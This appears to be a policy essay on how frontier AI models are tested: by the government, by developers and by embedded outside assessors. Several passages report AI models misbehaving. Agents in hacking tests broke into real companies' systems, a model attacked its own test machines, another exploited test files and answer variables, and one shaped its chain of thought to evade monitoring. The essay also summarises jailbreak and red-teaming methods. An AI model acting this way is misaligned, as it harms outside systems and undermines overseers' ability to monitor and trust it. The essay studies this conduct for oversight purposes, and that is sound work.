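The framework also limits employees' access to the model during the review, but it isn't clear whose employees. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, takes the rule to cover the developer's own staff. That would be a substantial restriction, since developers often use a new model internally long before they sell it, and an unreleased OpenAI model played a part in a recent break-in at another company. If the rule covers only government employees, it is an ordinary precaution against leaks. The order's reference to "insider-risk" fits both readings.

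Secure storage is needed because, as the Congressional Research Service warns, collecting sensitive details of models and cyber threats in federal systems could make those systems a target. A foreign intelligence service that broke into them might learn about several companies' models at once.

### What has happened since

The government was reviewing models before it had a framework. On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 and its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone, and Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days. According to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, the department acted on a warning from a private company, a report that researchers at Amazon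 had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards.

Two weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that the company didn't think this kind of process should become the long-term default. General release followed on July 9. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Google gave the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model in July. Adam Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, a think tank, concludes that the scheme is "voluntary" in name only. That seems at least partly right, because any developer considering a government request in late June had just watched a competitor lose its main product.

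There is much less public information about events since August. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* said the framework would probably mirror reviews that were already under way. In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed which models the framework covers and who has access to it as unanswered. Nobody outside the process can tell whether the classified benchmark is any good, or how often officials have used it.

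On October 4, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). The charter it adopted on October 15 gave it until about February 12, 2027 to settle how the government should handle AI. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force's members decided to ask the White House's science advisers to study the risks of AI, and that they discussed no new laws or rules. Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary and one of the task force's vice chairs, is to build a system through which developers warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks.

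Under these plans, the task force would not test models itself. Incident reports could still improve the classified tests, because testers could base a test on how a model broke into a real company. So far, the main effect has been to put the country's top intelligence official in charge of a large part of AI policy.

### The testers and their tools

The founding members of the TRAINS Taskforce in November 2024 included the Defense Department with the NSA, the Energy Department with ten of its national laboratories, Homeland Security with CISA, and the National Institutes of Health. NIST's AI centre chairs it. The taskforce's remit is wider than the June 2026 order's, covering nuclear, chemical and biological security as well as hacking, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. Members develop tests and run red-teaming exercises together. By May 2026 more than ten agencies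 were taking part, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*.

The choice between a civilian centre and the security agencies is partly artificial, because the two already work together through the TRAINS taskforce. The centre has agreements with developers, some of which allow classified testing, and the agencies have the classified information. Through the taskforce, staff from across the government can join the centre's evaluations and comment on them. The new order moves the final decision to the NSA, which was already helping with the tests.

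The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies also want to test the AI products they use themselves. On March 11, 2026, the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the military, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence asked companies to build them an "evaluation harness". A harness is software that gives a model its tasks, runs it, and records and scores what it does. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an ‘evaluation harness’* (2026), the project is called MYSTIC DEPOT, and the harness must work on ordinary networks, in classified clouds and on machines with no outside connection. The agencies also asked for a way to write benchmarks that are hard to game, for unclassified, secret and top secret work.

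The harness must be able to test any company's system. *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned* (Peck, 2026) reports that the agencies want it to give no systematic advantage to particular vendors or designs. They want it to run automated attacks on the AI and simulate the failing networks troops might have in a war. They also want to compare people working alone, AI working alone and the two together. This last comparison is sensible because an AI that scores well alone may still slow down the analyst who has to check its work.

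Here the military wants to know whether a product will help its own staff, whereas the NSA's benchmark measures how much damage a model could do in anyone's hands. Both tests need secure machines and secret tasks. The request also shows how much classified testing depends on private firms, which had 13 days to propose tools to evaluate their own industry's products.

### The secret threshold

Smaller developers complain that they can't prepare for a threshold they aren't allowed to see. Ropes & Gray confirms that developers may not know in advance whether a model meets it. They also can't comment on a draft of the criteria, as they usually could when a federal agency sets a standard. A start-up planning a launch would like to know whether to allow an extra month for a review, and which capabilities would trigger one.

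The largest companies are better placed. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft of the framework. In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and right wrote to the White House asking it to publish the framework, arguing that secrecy entrenches the biggest developers (Stan, 2026, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*). Smaller and open-source companies were mostly absent from the August briefings, though Forlini found that some smaller firms attended. Nolan reports that some small developers also worry customers will start to prefer models that look "government-approved".

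The administration has answered briefly. A White House official told Axios that it was talking to "many more" companies than the big three, and that the White House wouldn't share material with everyone just because it was unclassified.

A better defence is that the order lets any developer ask whether its model qualifies, and lets officials share their assessments with developers "as appropriate". Many companies with less advanced systems will probably fall outside the framework, so a typical start-up may never need to know where the threshold is. But a developer close to the threshold has to show its model to the government to find out whether it qualifies, and "as appropriate" lets officials decide how much to explain.

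The complaint is stronger against secret rules than against secret test questions. The Atlantic Council proposes that some technical details of the benchmark could stay classified, while the government would publish which capabilities trigger a review, how serious a danger must be before it restricts a model, how much notice it gives the developer and how the developer can appeal. This would do the security agencies little harm, because an attacker would learn almost nothing from a public statement that the NSA reviews any model able to break into a well-defended network without human help. An exact score would reveal more, but a start-up can plan a launch without one.

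Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to catch. Anyone can read the specification for NIST's public safety test and notice that its two error weights look reversed. If the NSA's benchmark had a similar fault, only people with a clearance could find it, and a developer whose model ended up on the wrong side of the threshold would have no way to show why.

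## The case for testing by the developers themselves

By the time the NSA sees a model, the developer has probably been testing it for months. Supporters of developer-led testing think the company should keep doing most of the testing because it can start earliest and fix a problem on the day its staff find it. They add that a developer has good reason to be careful because it bears the consequences when something goes wrong, as Anthropic did when it had to shut off Fable 5.

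The best evidence for this view comes from GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on September 3, 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company's own red-teamers could read the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering) and the internal policies behind its safeguards. They found new jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around safeguards, and OpenAI added defences against them. OpenAI also hired four private red-teaming firms and gave them more access than a customer gets, but less than its own staff. None of the four found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one.

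OpenAI's staff also seem to have drawn out more of the model's hacking ability than outside testers did. Irregular, a security firm that tested Astra, saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a widely used browser to attack, with up to 64 helper agents and no hints. After 29 hours it had broken into a version that turned out to lack some of the usual protections, and after another 12 it had broken into the official release. The two groups used different targets, so the comparison isn't exact. Still, one would expect the opposite result if company testers were trying not to find anything.

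### From threat model to system card

A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) came out two days before OpenAI's. It covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model released with stricter safeguards for the public and looser ones for vetted users.

Testing starts with a threat model, a description of who might do harm, how, and what the AI would add. For hacking, OpenAI worried about a self-spreading attack on widely used software, the disruption of critical infrastructure, and a break-in costing billions at international financial systems. It also considered attacks that Astra might start unprompted. For biology, both companies distinguish between helping people with little training make a known weapon and helping experts make a new one. Outside specialists advise on the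 threat models (OpenAI held a two-day workshop with 25 of them), but the company decides which threats to include.

The company also sets the capability thresholds, in a published policy called a safety framework. OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy. Astra was the first model to reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for hacking. A model reaches this threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

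Somebody then has to turn sentences like these into numbers. In one new biology test, the model predicts how mutations will change the function of a human protein. Astra scored 0.40, below the provisional threshold of 0.60. OpenAI set that threshold after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts, and admits that choosing the number was difficult.

Anthropic runs most of its capability tests in-house, on several snapshots (copies of the model saved during training), including a "helpful-only" version without safeguards. Some of the tests rely on human judgment. Anthropic asked experts to plan a catastrophe with the model's help and rate that help from 0 to 4. The biologists' median rating was 2, which means the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two chemists thought the model was comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. Anthropic's staff had to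 decide how to interpret these differences.

Testers with close access to a model can find problems with a score that an outsider who received only the final scores would miss. Astra got 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known software flaws into attacks. But OpenAI noticed that in one task Astra had failed to exploit the assigned flaw and had succeeded by recalling a different one. It suspected that Astra had seen old flaws in training, so it built a second test from flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. In a biology test, some earlier versions of the model worked out how many answers were correct from a variable whose name included "single_true".

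Refusals can mislead testers too. Astra scored 63% on 60 questions about practical laboratory knowledge, below the 80% threshold. Many of its wrong answers were refusals, and when OpenAI counted the refusals as correct, the score rose to 90%.

The company then attacks its own safeguards. OpenAI's staff retried old jailbreaks, then tried variations on them, then used automated attackers to search for new ones. One part of this work took about 200,000 hours of computing on an A100, an older Nvidia chip, or about 23 years on a single chip. This excludes the computing the automated attackers used.

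Contractors also test the safeguards. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, found that Astra refused 83% of the requests it should have refused, up from 66% for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI chose the contractors and decided what each could see.

The release decision also belongs to the company. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, senior leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. The committee can delay a release. *Openai independent safety board stop model releases* questioned the committee's independence in 2024 because its members also sat on the company's main board.

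At Anthropic, a Responsible Scaling Officer oversees compliance with the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. Under an earlier version, that officer and the chief executive decided whether a model was safely below a threshold. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission, have to approve Anthropic's risk report in one case, when the company justifies going ahead partly by arguing that its model adds little to existing risk. Since April 2026 the Trust has also been able to ask for an outside review of these reports, according to Anthropic's list of changes to the policy.

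Finally, the company decides what to publish. OpenAI's published account of Astra's safeguards summarizes a longer internal report, which contains details that could help attackers. OpenAI also corrected parts of the system card after publishing it, including health scores that were wrong because a test had been misconfigured.

### Objections to heavier state testing

The software industry has welcomed some government testing but objects to anything more burdensome. When Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May 2026 to let CAISI test their models, Aaron Cooper of the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, called the centre "the right institutional home" for this work. Cooper also says in Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* that the federal government should lead such testing and that companies should take part voluntarily.

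The most obvious argument for leaving testing to developers is that government review would delay releases. OpenAI released Astra eight weeks after the general release of GPT-5.6, and a 30-day review would take more than half of that time. Defenders would also have to wait. But government testers could work alongside the company's own, and OpenAI held back parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks without any law requiring it. Delay is a more serious worry if review becomes compulsory and the government hires too few testers, because 30 days could then easily become 90.

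Developers also worry about leaks. Anyone who stole a model's trained parameters could run it without safeguards, and in 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers had taken records on more than 21 million people from its personnel agency. However, testers can do a lot without holding the parameters. OpenAI already lets private contractors test unreleased models, and SecureBio, a small non-profit, had a version of Astra without the usual refusals. If SecureBio can test such a model safely, a government laboratory probably can too. Trade secrets are harder to protect, because an official who has seen how three companies build their safeguards may later work for a fourth.

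The third fear is that a voluntary review will turn into a licence. The limited release of GPT-5.6 made this fear reasonable. An informal licence may be worse for a developer than a formal one because it has no published criteria or right of appeal.

But the government forced Fable 5 offline using only export controls and did not need a testing programme to do so. If the state did less testing, officials would have the same powers but know less about the models they were using them on. The fear of a licence is therefore a better reason to set clear limits on what officials may do with test results than to stop them from testing.

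### The incentive problem

A company that tests its own model gains from releasing it, chooses the tests and decides what to publish. Even an honest tester has a lot of room for judgment. CSET points out that when a company organises red-teaming, it is predicting how its model will affect the world. Those predictions determine who joins the red team, which scenarios they try and what the company does about the results.

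Developers pay for only part of the damage their failures cause. Suppose that releasing a model a month early would earn a company $1 billion, with a 1% chance of causing $200 billion in harm. The expected harm is $2 billion, so the release is a bad idea. But if the company would go bankrupt after paying $50 billion, its own expected loss is only $500 million, so it still expects to profit from the release.

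Safety frameworks can make this worse. Under Anthropic's old policy, declaring that a model had reached a threshold could trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause, which gave the company a reason not to declare it. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic cited this incentive as a reason for rewriting the policy in February 2026. The new version dropped the commitment to pause if the company couldn't keep risks acceptably low. Anthropic argued that if it paused alone, less careful developers could take the lead. Williams and Freund largely accept this reasoning but think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks.

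Companies have loosened other rules as well. In April 2025, OpenAI stopped treating mass manipulation as a critical risk, according to Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025). *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) reports that the company also said it might adjust its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without similar protections. The Financial Times reported the same month that OpenAI had cut the time it gave staff and outside groups to test new models from months to days. In May 2025, Anthropic amended a footnote so that its next security standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it applied that standard to.

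Each change may have had a sensible explanation, but it is suspicious when a company relaxes a rule shortly before the rule would have required it to give something up.

Ambiguous results also leave room for bias. Without its safeguards, Mythos 5.1 scored in the range that Anthropic associates with its threshold for harmful manipulation. The company called the result inconclusive because the test used simulated people as targets and appeared to have become too easy. OpenAI had a similar problem in biology. Astra passed the thresholds on three of four tests, but two of those tests may have become too easy. OpenAI cautiously treated the model as dangerous. This probably had little downside for the company, since it already had the necessary safeguards from earlier models.

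Developers can also be too confident in their own work. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it wrote that breaking the model's hacking safeguards was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". That same month, the government received a report that Amazon researchers had found a way around the model's safeguards.

Some of the safeguards in that release also suited Anthropic commercially. Anthropic had limited how much Fable 5 would help people develop frontier language models, which is what its competitors do. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* calls this limit the damaging part of the safety story and criticizes Anthropic for disclosing it deep in the system card.

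Developers have delayed or restricted valuable products. Anthropic initially gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected defenders and providers of critical software, and said it would offer similar abilities to everyone only once it had strong enough safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in some of the company's most advanced training, including part of Astra's. OpenAI kept some larger training runs on hold for longer and restarted one of them on August 28.

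The pause is good evidence that OpenAI will accept a delay, but weaker evidence that internal testing works. It followed an incident in which AI agents taking a hacking test for OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then built a test that tempted models to attack the computers running it instead of solving the assigned problem. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked them in more than half of the trials, while Astra never did.

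Developers also publish findings that make them look bad. OpenAI reported that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. When told to control what it wrote in its chain of thought, for example by avoiding certain words, Astra succeeded 61% of the time at one length of reasoning, compared with 16% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed that Mythos 5.1 had exploited a flaw in a test environment to read files outside it and was less honest under pressure than recent Claude models.

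In 2024, Anthropic listed several ways it had broken its own policy. It had finished one round of tests three days late and had run some tests without basic elicitation techniques. To address the lateness, it extended the interval between tests from three months to six.

*Behold Mythos!* mentions observers who suspect that Anthropic stresses the danger of its models to persuade the market that it has the most powerful technology. That motive might explain why a company would boast that its model is alarmingly good at hacking, but it is a poor explanation for admitting that a model is less honest, since no customer wants that.

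Overall, the incentive seems to have affected the rules and the doubtful cases more than the honesty of individual results. This conclusion could be too generous, because outsiders can count only the faults that developers disclose. Williams and Freund's complaint that Anthropic is "grading its own homework" applies to OpenAI too. Both companies have since let outside assessors work inside them, which suggests that not everyone trusts the companies' own reports.

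### What California and New York require

Safety frameworks began as voluntary promises, but two states have made parts of them compulsory. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework that explains how they test for catastrophic risks and decide how to respond. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days and regularly send it summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The law also protects employees who raise concerns.

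New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, and can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation.

OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to show how its practices fit California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice, and Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework for the same purpose. The laws make it riskier for a company to ignore its own framework, but the company still writes it. Under SB 53, a developer that weakens its framework must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

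Neither law gives the state's own testers a role. California can fine a developer for a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, but it would mostly have to rely on a whistleblower, an outside researcher or an accident to discover that the statement is false.

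## The case for independent outside assessors

Supporters of outside assessors want independent specialists to work inside AI companies and check their safety claims. These specialists would see most of what the developer sees, understand it, and publish their conclusions even if the developer dislikes them. A government office could do this too, but it is exposed to politics, as CAISI's changes of name and leadership show. An outside group can keep the same staff and rules when the president changes.

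Outside testers used to get a model shortly before its release, when training was nearly over. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because some of the worst dangers arise while a company is still using a model internally. The break-in at Hugging Face happened much earlier in development, so no test of a finished model could have caught it. Many risks also depend on facts about the company's procedures that testers can't learn by prompting the model, such as whether the company's monitoring covers every copy of it.

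Outsiders have already found problems of this kind. A METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and, according to METR, found several new vulnerabilities.

Preparing for an outside review can also help. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had got into other organisations' real systems during hacking tests. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, its staff came across a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a much wider later search, of roughly 481 million transcripts, which found nothing else as serious. Anthropic found the fourth incident itself, but it might not have looked again if it hadn't been preparing transcripts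 for METR.

An outside group can also work with several competitors at once. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which they would not have done for a rival.

### Who pays and who can cut the report

A developer that contracts a red team pays it, sets the scope of its work and decides which findings go into the system card. The firms that attacked GPT-6 Astra's safeguards worked on this basis. Contractors may still have some freedom over how they test, and OpenAI describes some of its external testing as open-ended work in which outside teams use their own methods. But the public usually learns about the results from the developer.

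Non-profit evaluators such as METR and Transluce, a research lab that studies how AI models behave, rely mainly on donations and grants and choose many of their own research questions. But the developer normally reads the report before publication and can remove confidential material. In METR's four-company exercise, each company had to approve the release of its own non-public information.

Embedded assessors work inside the company, where they can watch a model during training and talk to the people building it. They negotiate with the developer over the scope of their work and the right to cut material. Funding arrangements vary. Transluce takes computing, equipment and a desk from OpenAI, but no money. Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate its models. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at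 least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic admitted in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better.

An auditor required by law differs from all of these because the developer can't refuse the audit. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits start in 2028. In financial auditing, the audited company pays the auditor, but the law and professional standards set the scope, and the company can't edit the auditor's opinion. If Illinois's audits work the same way, a developer won't be able to avoid an audit but could still look for a lenient auditor.

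### Six METR staff at Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access and compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a team from METR had started. Anthropic has given the team's six members company equipment and a workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

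Anthropic says it can't publish all its safety evidence, because some would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. It therefore shows the evidence to outside evaluators, who tell the public what they conclude from it. One of these evaluators, METR, will publish its risk assessments. Anthropic can't veto them, but it can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

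A report METR published three weeks later shows how much a developer can remove even without a veto. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how far AI is speeding up the company's own research. For this assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster. METR was free to give its main conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

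Anthropic did allow an outside assessor to publish a conclusion that was awkward for the company. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day as the Risk Report, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models had been low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

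Anthropic's reason for the redactions is believable, since a rival would want to know how the company speeds up research. But the redactions would also hide any mistakes by METR. METR wrote that much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust its judgment as well as its honesty.

### OpenAI's four agreements

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar promise in September. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations, each covering a different subject.

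Apollo Research is sending six people for four months. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) explains that they will investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards), including failures the company's own tests may have missed. Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December, to examine whether OpenAI's internal tests catch deception and manipulation.

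The fourth organisation is Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside neural networks. It will publish some findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. This looks a lot like contract work, as Mowshowitz (2026) says in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

The assessors publish their own reports, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company had already asked for time to fix problems before publication, in principles it issued in September. A delay makes sense when a report describes a weakness that attackers could use, but less so when it finds that the company's tests are poor.

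Under Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI can't redact a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* discloses a more serious limit. Transluce will test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish any results about such models. The full report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. So if Transluce found that an unreleased model was deceiving its testers, it could tell the committee but not the public. This matters because danger from models in internal use is one of the main reasons for having embedded assessors.

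Transluce also wrote that its access was not comparable to an employee's, and critics quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) made the same complaint about the whole programme. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

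METR's October review of Anthropic illustrates what an outside assessor can add, even with fairly little access. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's internal version of its August 2026 report. Anthropic had agreed the terms before it announced employee-like access. They allowed it to veto the review or redact any part of it, but it did neither. METR made minor changes after the company commented but kept all its conclusions.

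Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes a layered argument that this was unlikely to lead to a catastrophe. It argues that the models probably weren't hiding strong abilities, that severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour was very unlikely to have escaped notice, and that monitoring and other controls would probably prevent the worst harm from milder misalignment.

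METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low. But it agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and it gave much less weight to their training or the company's safeguards. Once a model is capable enough to cause a catastrophe, the argument for low risk will have to rest on training and safeguards, which METR found less convincing.

METR also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and it wasn't confident that the methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made METR think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public report would therefore have been too optimistic about the monitoring without being able to tell.

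METR had previously accepted an Anthropic conclusion but not the argument for it. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the company's claim that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. The claim relied partly on a survey about how people used the model, and METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR also thought the survey was too small and too crude to reveal much about the overall risk. It would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the evidence in Anthropic's report alone, but it agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

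In May, October and November, METR ended up agreeing with Anthropic about the level of risk. That could mean that METR is too friendly to Anthropic or that the risk was low. The May review makes the first explanation less likely, because METR explained what had changed its mind and published its criticism of a mistake as small as one survey answer.

### Ties, numbers and consent

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) answers "No", arguing that METR isn't independent, has too few staff, and has only the authority that Anthropic chooses to give it.

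METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would normally have to step aside. METR also grew out of the Alignment Research Center, which received about $1.5 million in 2022 from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, whose co-chief executive at the time was married to one of Anthropic's founders.

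Commercial assessors have different conflicts of interest. Accenture makes money by helping businesses use AI, so it gains when businesses trust AI products. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire turned it down.

Assessors and developers have offered some replies. OpenAI's agreements include rules on disclosing conflicts of interest and on cooling-off periods. Anthropic thinks evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess. Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, gives a better answer in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). Cotra wants assessors to publish as much of their evidence and methods as they can, so that other scientists can judge the quality of an investigation. That would make it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly assessor. This is a sensible test,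 and METR's November report on Anthropic mostly fails it because Anthropic removed so much of the evidence.

The critics have a point about how few assessors there are. METR appears in both companies' arrangements, which suggests that there aren't many groups to choose from. Six people also can't read much of what a large developer produces. At five minutes per transcript and 40 hours a week each, they would need 49 weeks to read the 141,000 transcripts in Anthropic's original search. In practice they have to rely on AI to search the transcripts, and Anthropic's original search, which was also automated, missed an incident.

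Money could help. METR had about $71 million in funding commitments in August 2026, seven times what CAISSI receives in a year, though the commitments may cover several years. The billions promised by Anthropic and Accenture would pay for far more people. But Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, and experts take time to train.

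The objection about consent is the hardest to answer. OpenAI must approve the Transluce staff and decides whether they get anything beyond the agreed access. Anthropic could presumably end METR's access. Both companies have made public pledges, including under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose signatories promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators. But the embarrassment of breaking such a pledge isn't much of a deterrent when a release worth billions is at stake.

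The assessors' main protection is the right to disclose limits on their access. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Apollo Research has a similar right. Readers can then discount a report when the company withheld something important. This works only if the assessor is willing to annoy a company it hopes to work with again. The signs so far are encouraging, as Transluce contradicted Altman's description of the access before its pilot had begun.

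### Federal research centres and legal audits

Mingyan Liu wants assessors who don't depend on developers for funding. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Liu proposes bringing federally funded research centres into the classified process under Executive Order 14409, in which the NSA helps set the standard and applies it. These centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, are private or university-run organisations that work for government agencies under long-term contracts.

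Under the proposal, the Defense Department would designate suitable centres as third-party assessors. They would provide an expert check on the evaluation standards, and federal officials with security clearances would still make the final decision. Liu bases this arrangement on FedRAMP, the programme through which the government approves cloud services for its own use after an outside assessor examines them. NIST would also publish criteria for choosing the "trusted partners" who get early access to covered models, so a hospital or utility could see whether it qualified.

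The centres already have secure buildings, technical staff and experience in cybersecurity. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers for funding and have no stake in whether a model counts as a covered frontier model. Liu accepts that an extra assessor would take time and money but thinks the burden is manageable.

The proposal would stop developers from paying their own assessors, but the centres would depend on the Defense Department instead. Because the department pays for much of their work and the NSA is part of it, the centres might hesitate to tell the NSA that its benchmark was bad. They also couldn't publish classified findings, so the public would learn less than it does from METR. FedRAMP approvals have often taken many months, but the government has at most 30 days with a covered model, so it would be more realistic for a centre to check the benchmark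 in advance than to examine every model.

Illinois's approach makes audits compulsory, so they do not require a company's consent, whereas Liu's applies to a federal scheme that is voluntary. Compulsory audits should also create steady demand for qualified auditors, though perhaps before enough are available.

Deciding what the auditors will check is a harder problem, and Illinois has given the field until 2028 to make a start on it. A financial auditor can compare a company's accounts with detailed accounting rules. Cotra argues that nothing similar exists for the risk of losing control of AI, because developers' claims about it are too vague to prove or disprove and there is no agreed way to measure the risk. An auditor might confirm that a company had run every test in its own safety framework without learning whether those tests were any good. Cotra would rather have outsiders investigate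 open questions and publish new evidence, which could later lead to standards.

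## What each tester is allowed to see

A tester can run only the tests that the company gives enough access for. A customer account is enough to check whether a model refuses to help build a bomb, but not to measure what the model could do with its safeguards off. To judge whether the company's own tests were good, the tester needs the company's records.

A few years ago, researchers still disagreed about whether outside testers needed more access than a customer gets. In 2024, Stephen Casper and colleagues argued that a tester who can only send questions and read answers can't do a rigorous audit. Developers have since given both governments and private firms versions of their models with the safeguards off, so the debate is now about how much deeper the access should go and who should get it.

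### Six levels of access

A tester with only the public interface can find out whether ordinary users can get past the safeguards. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that limits on the number of requests may allow too few runs for a reliable result. The tester also can't find anything dangerous until the model is already on sale.

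A developer can instead offer a private interface to a model with its refusals removed and filters switched off. The tester still has to think of the right prompt and can try only a tiny share of the possible ones. According to Charnock and colleagues, this kind of testing has proved unreliable for finding backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular input sets off.

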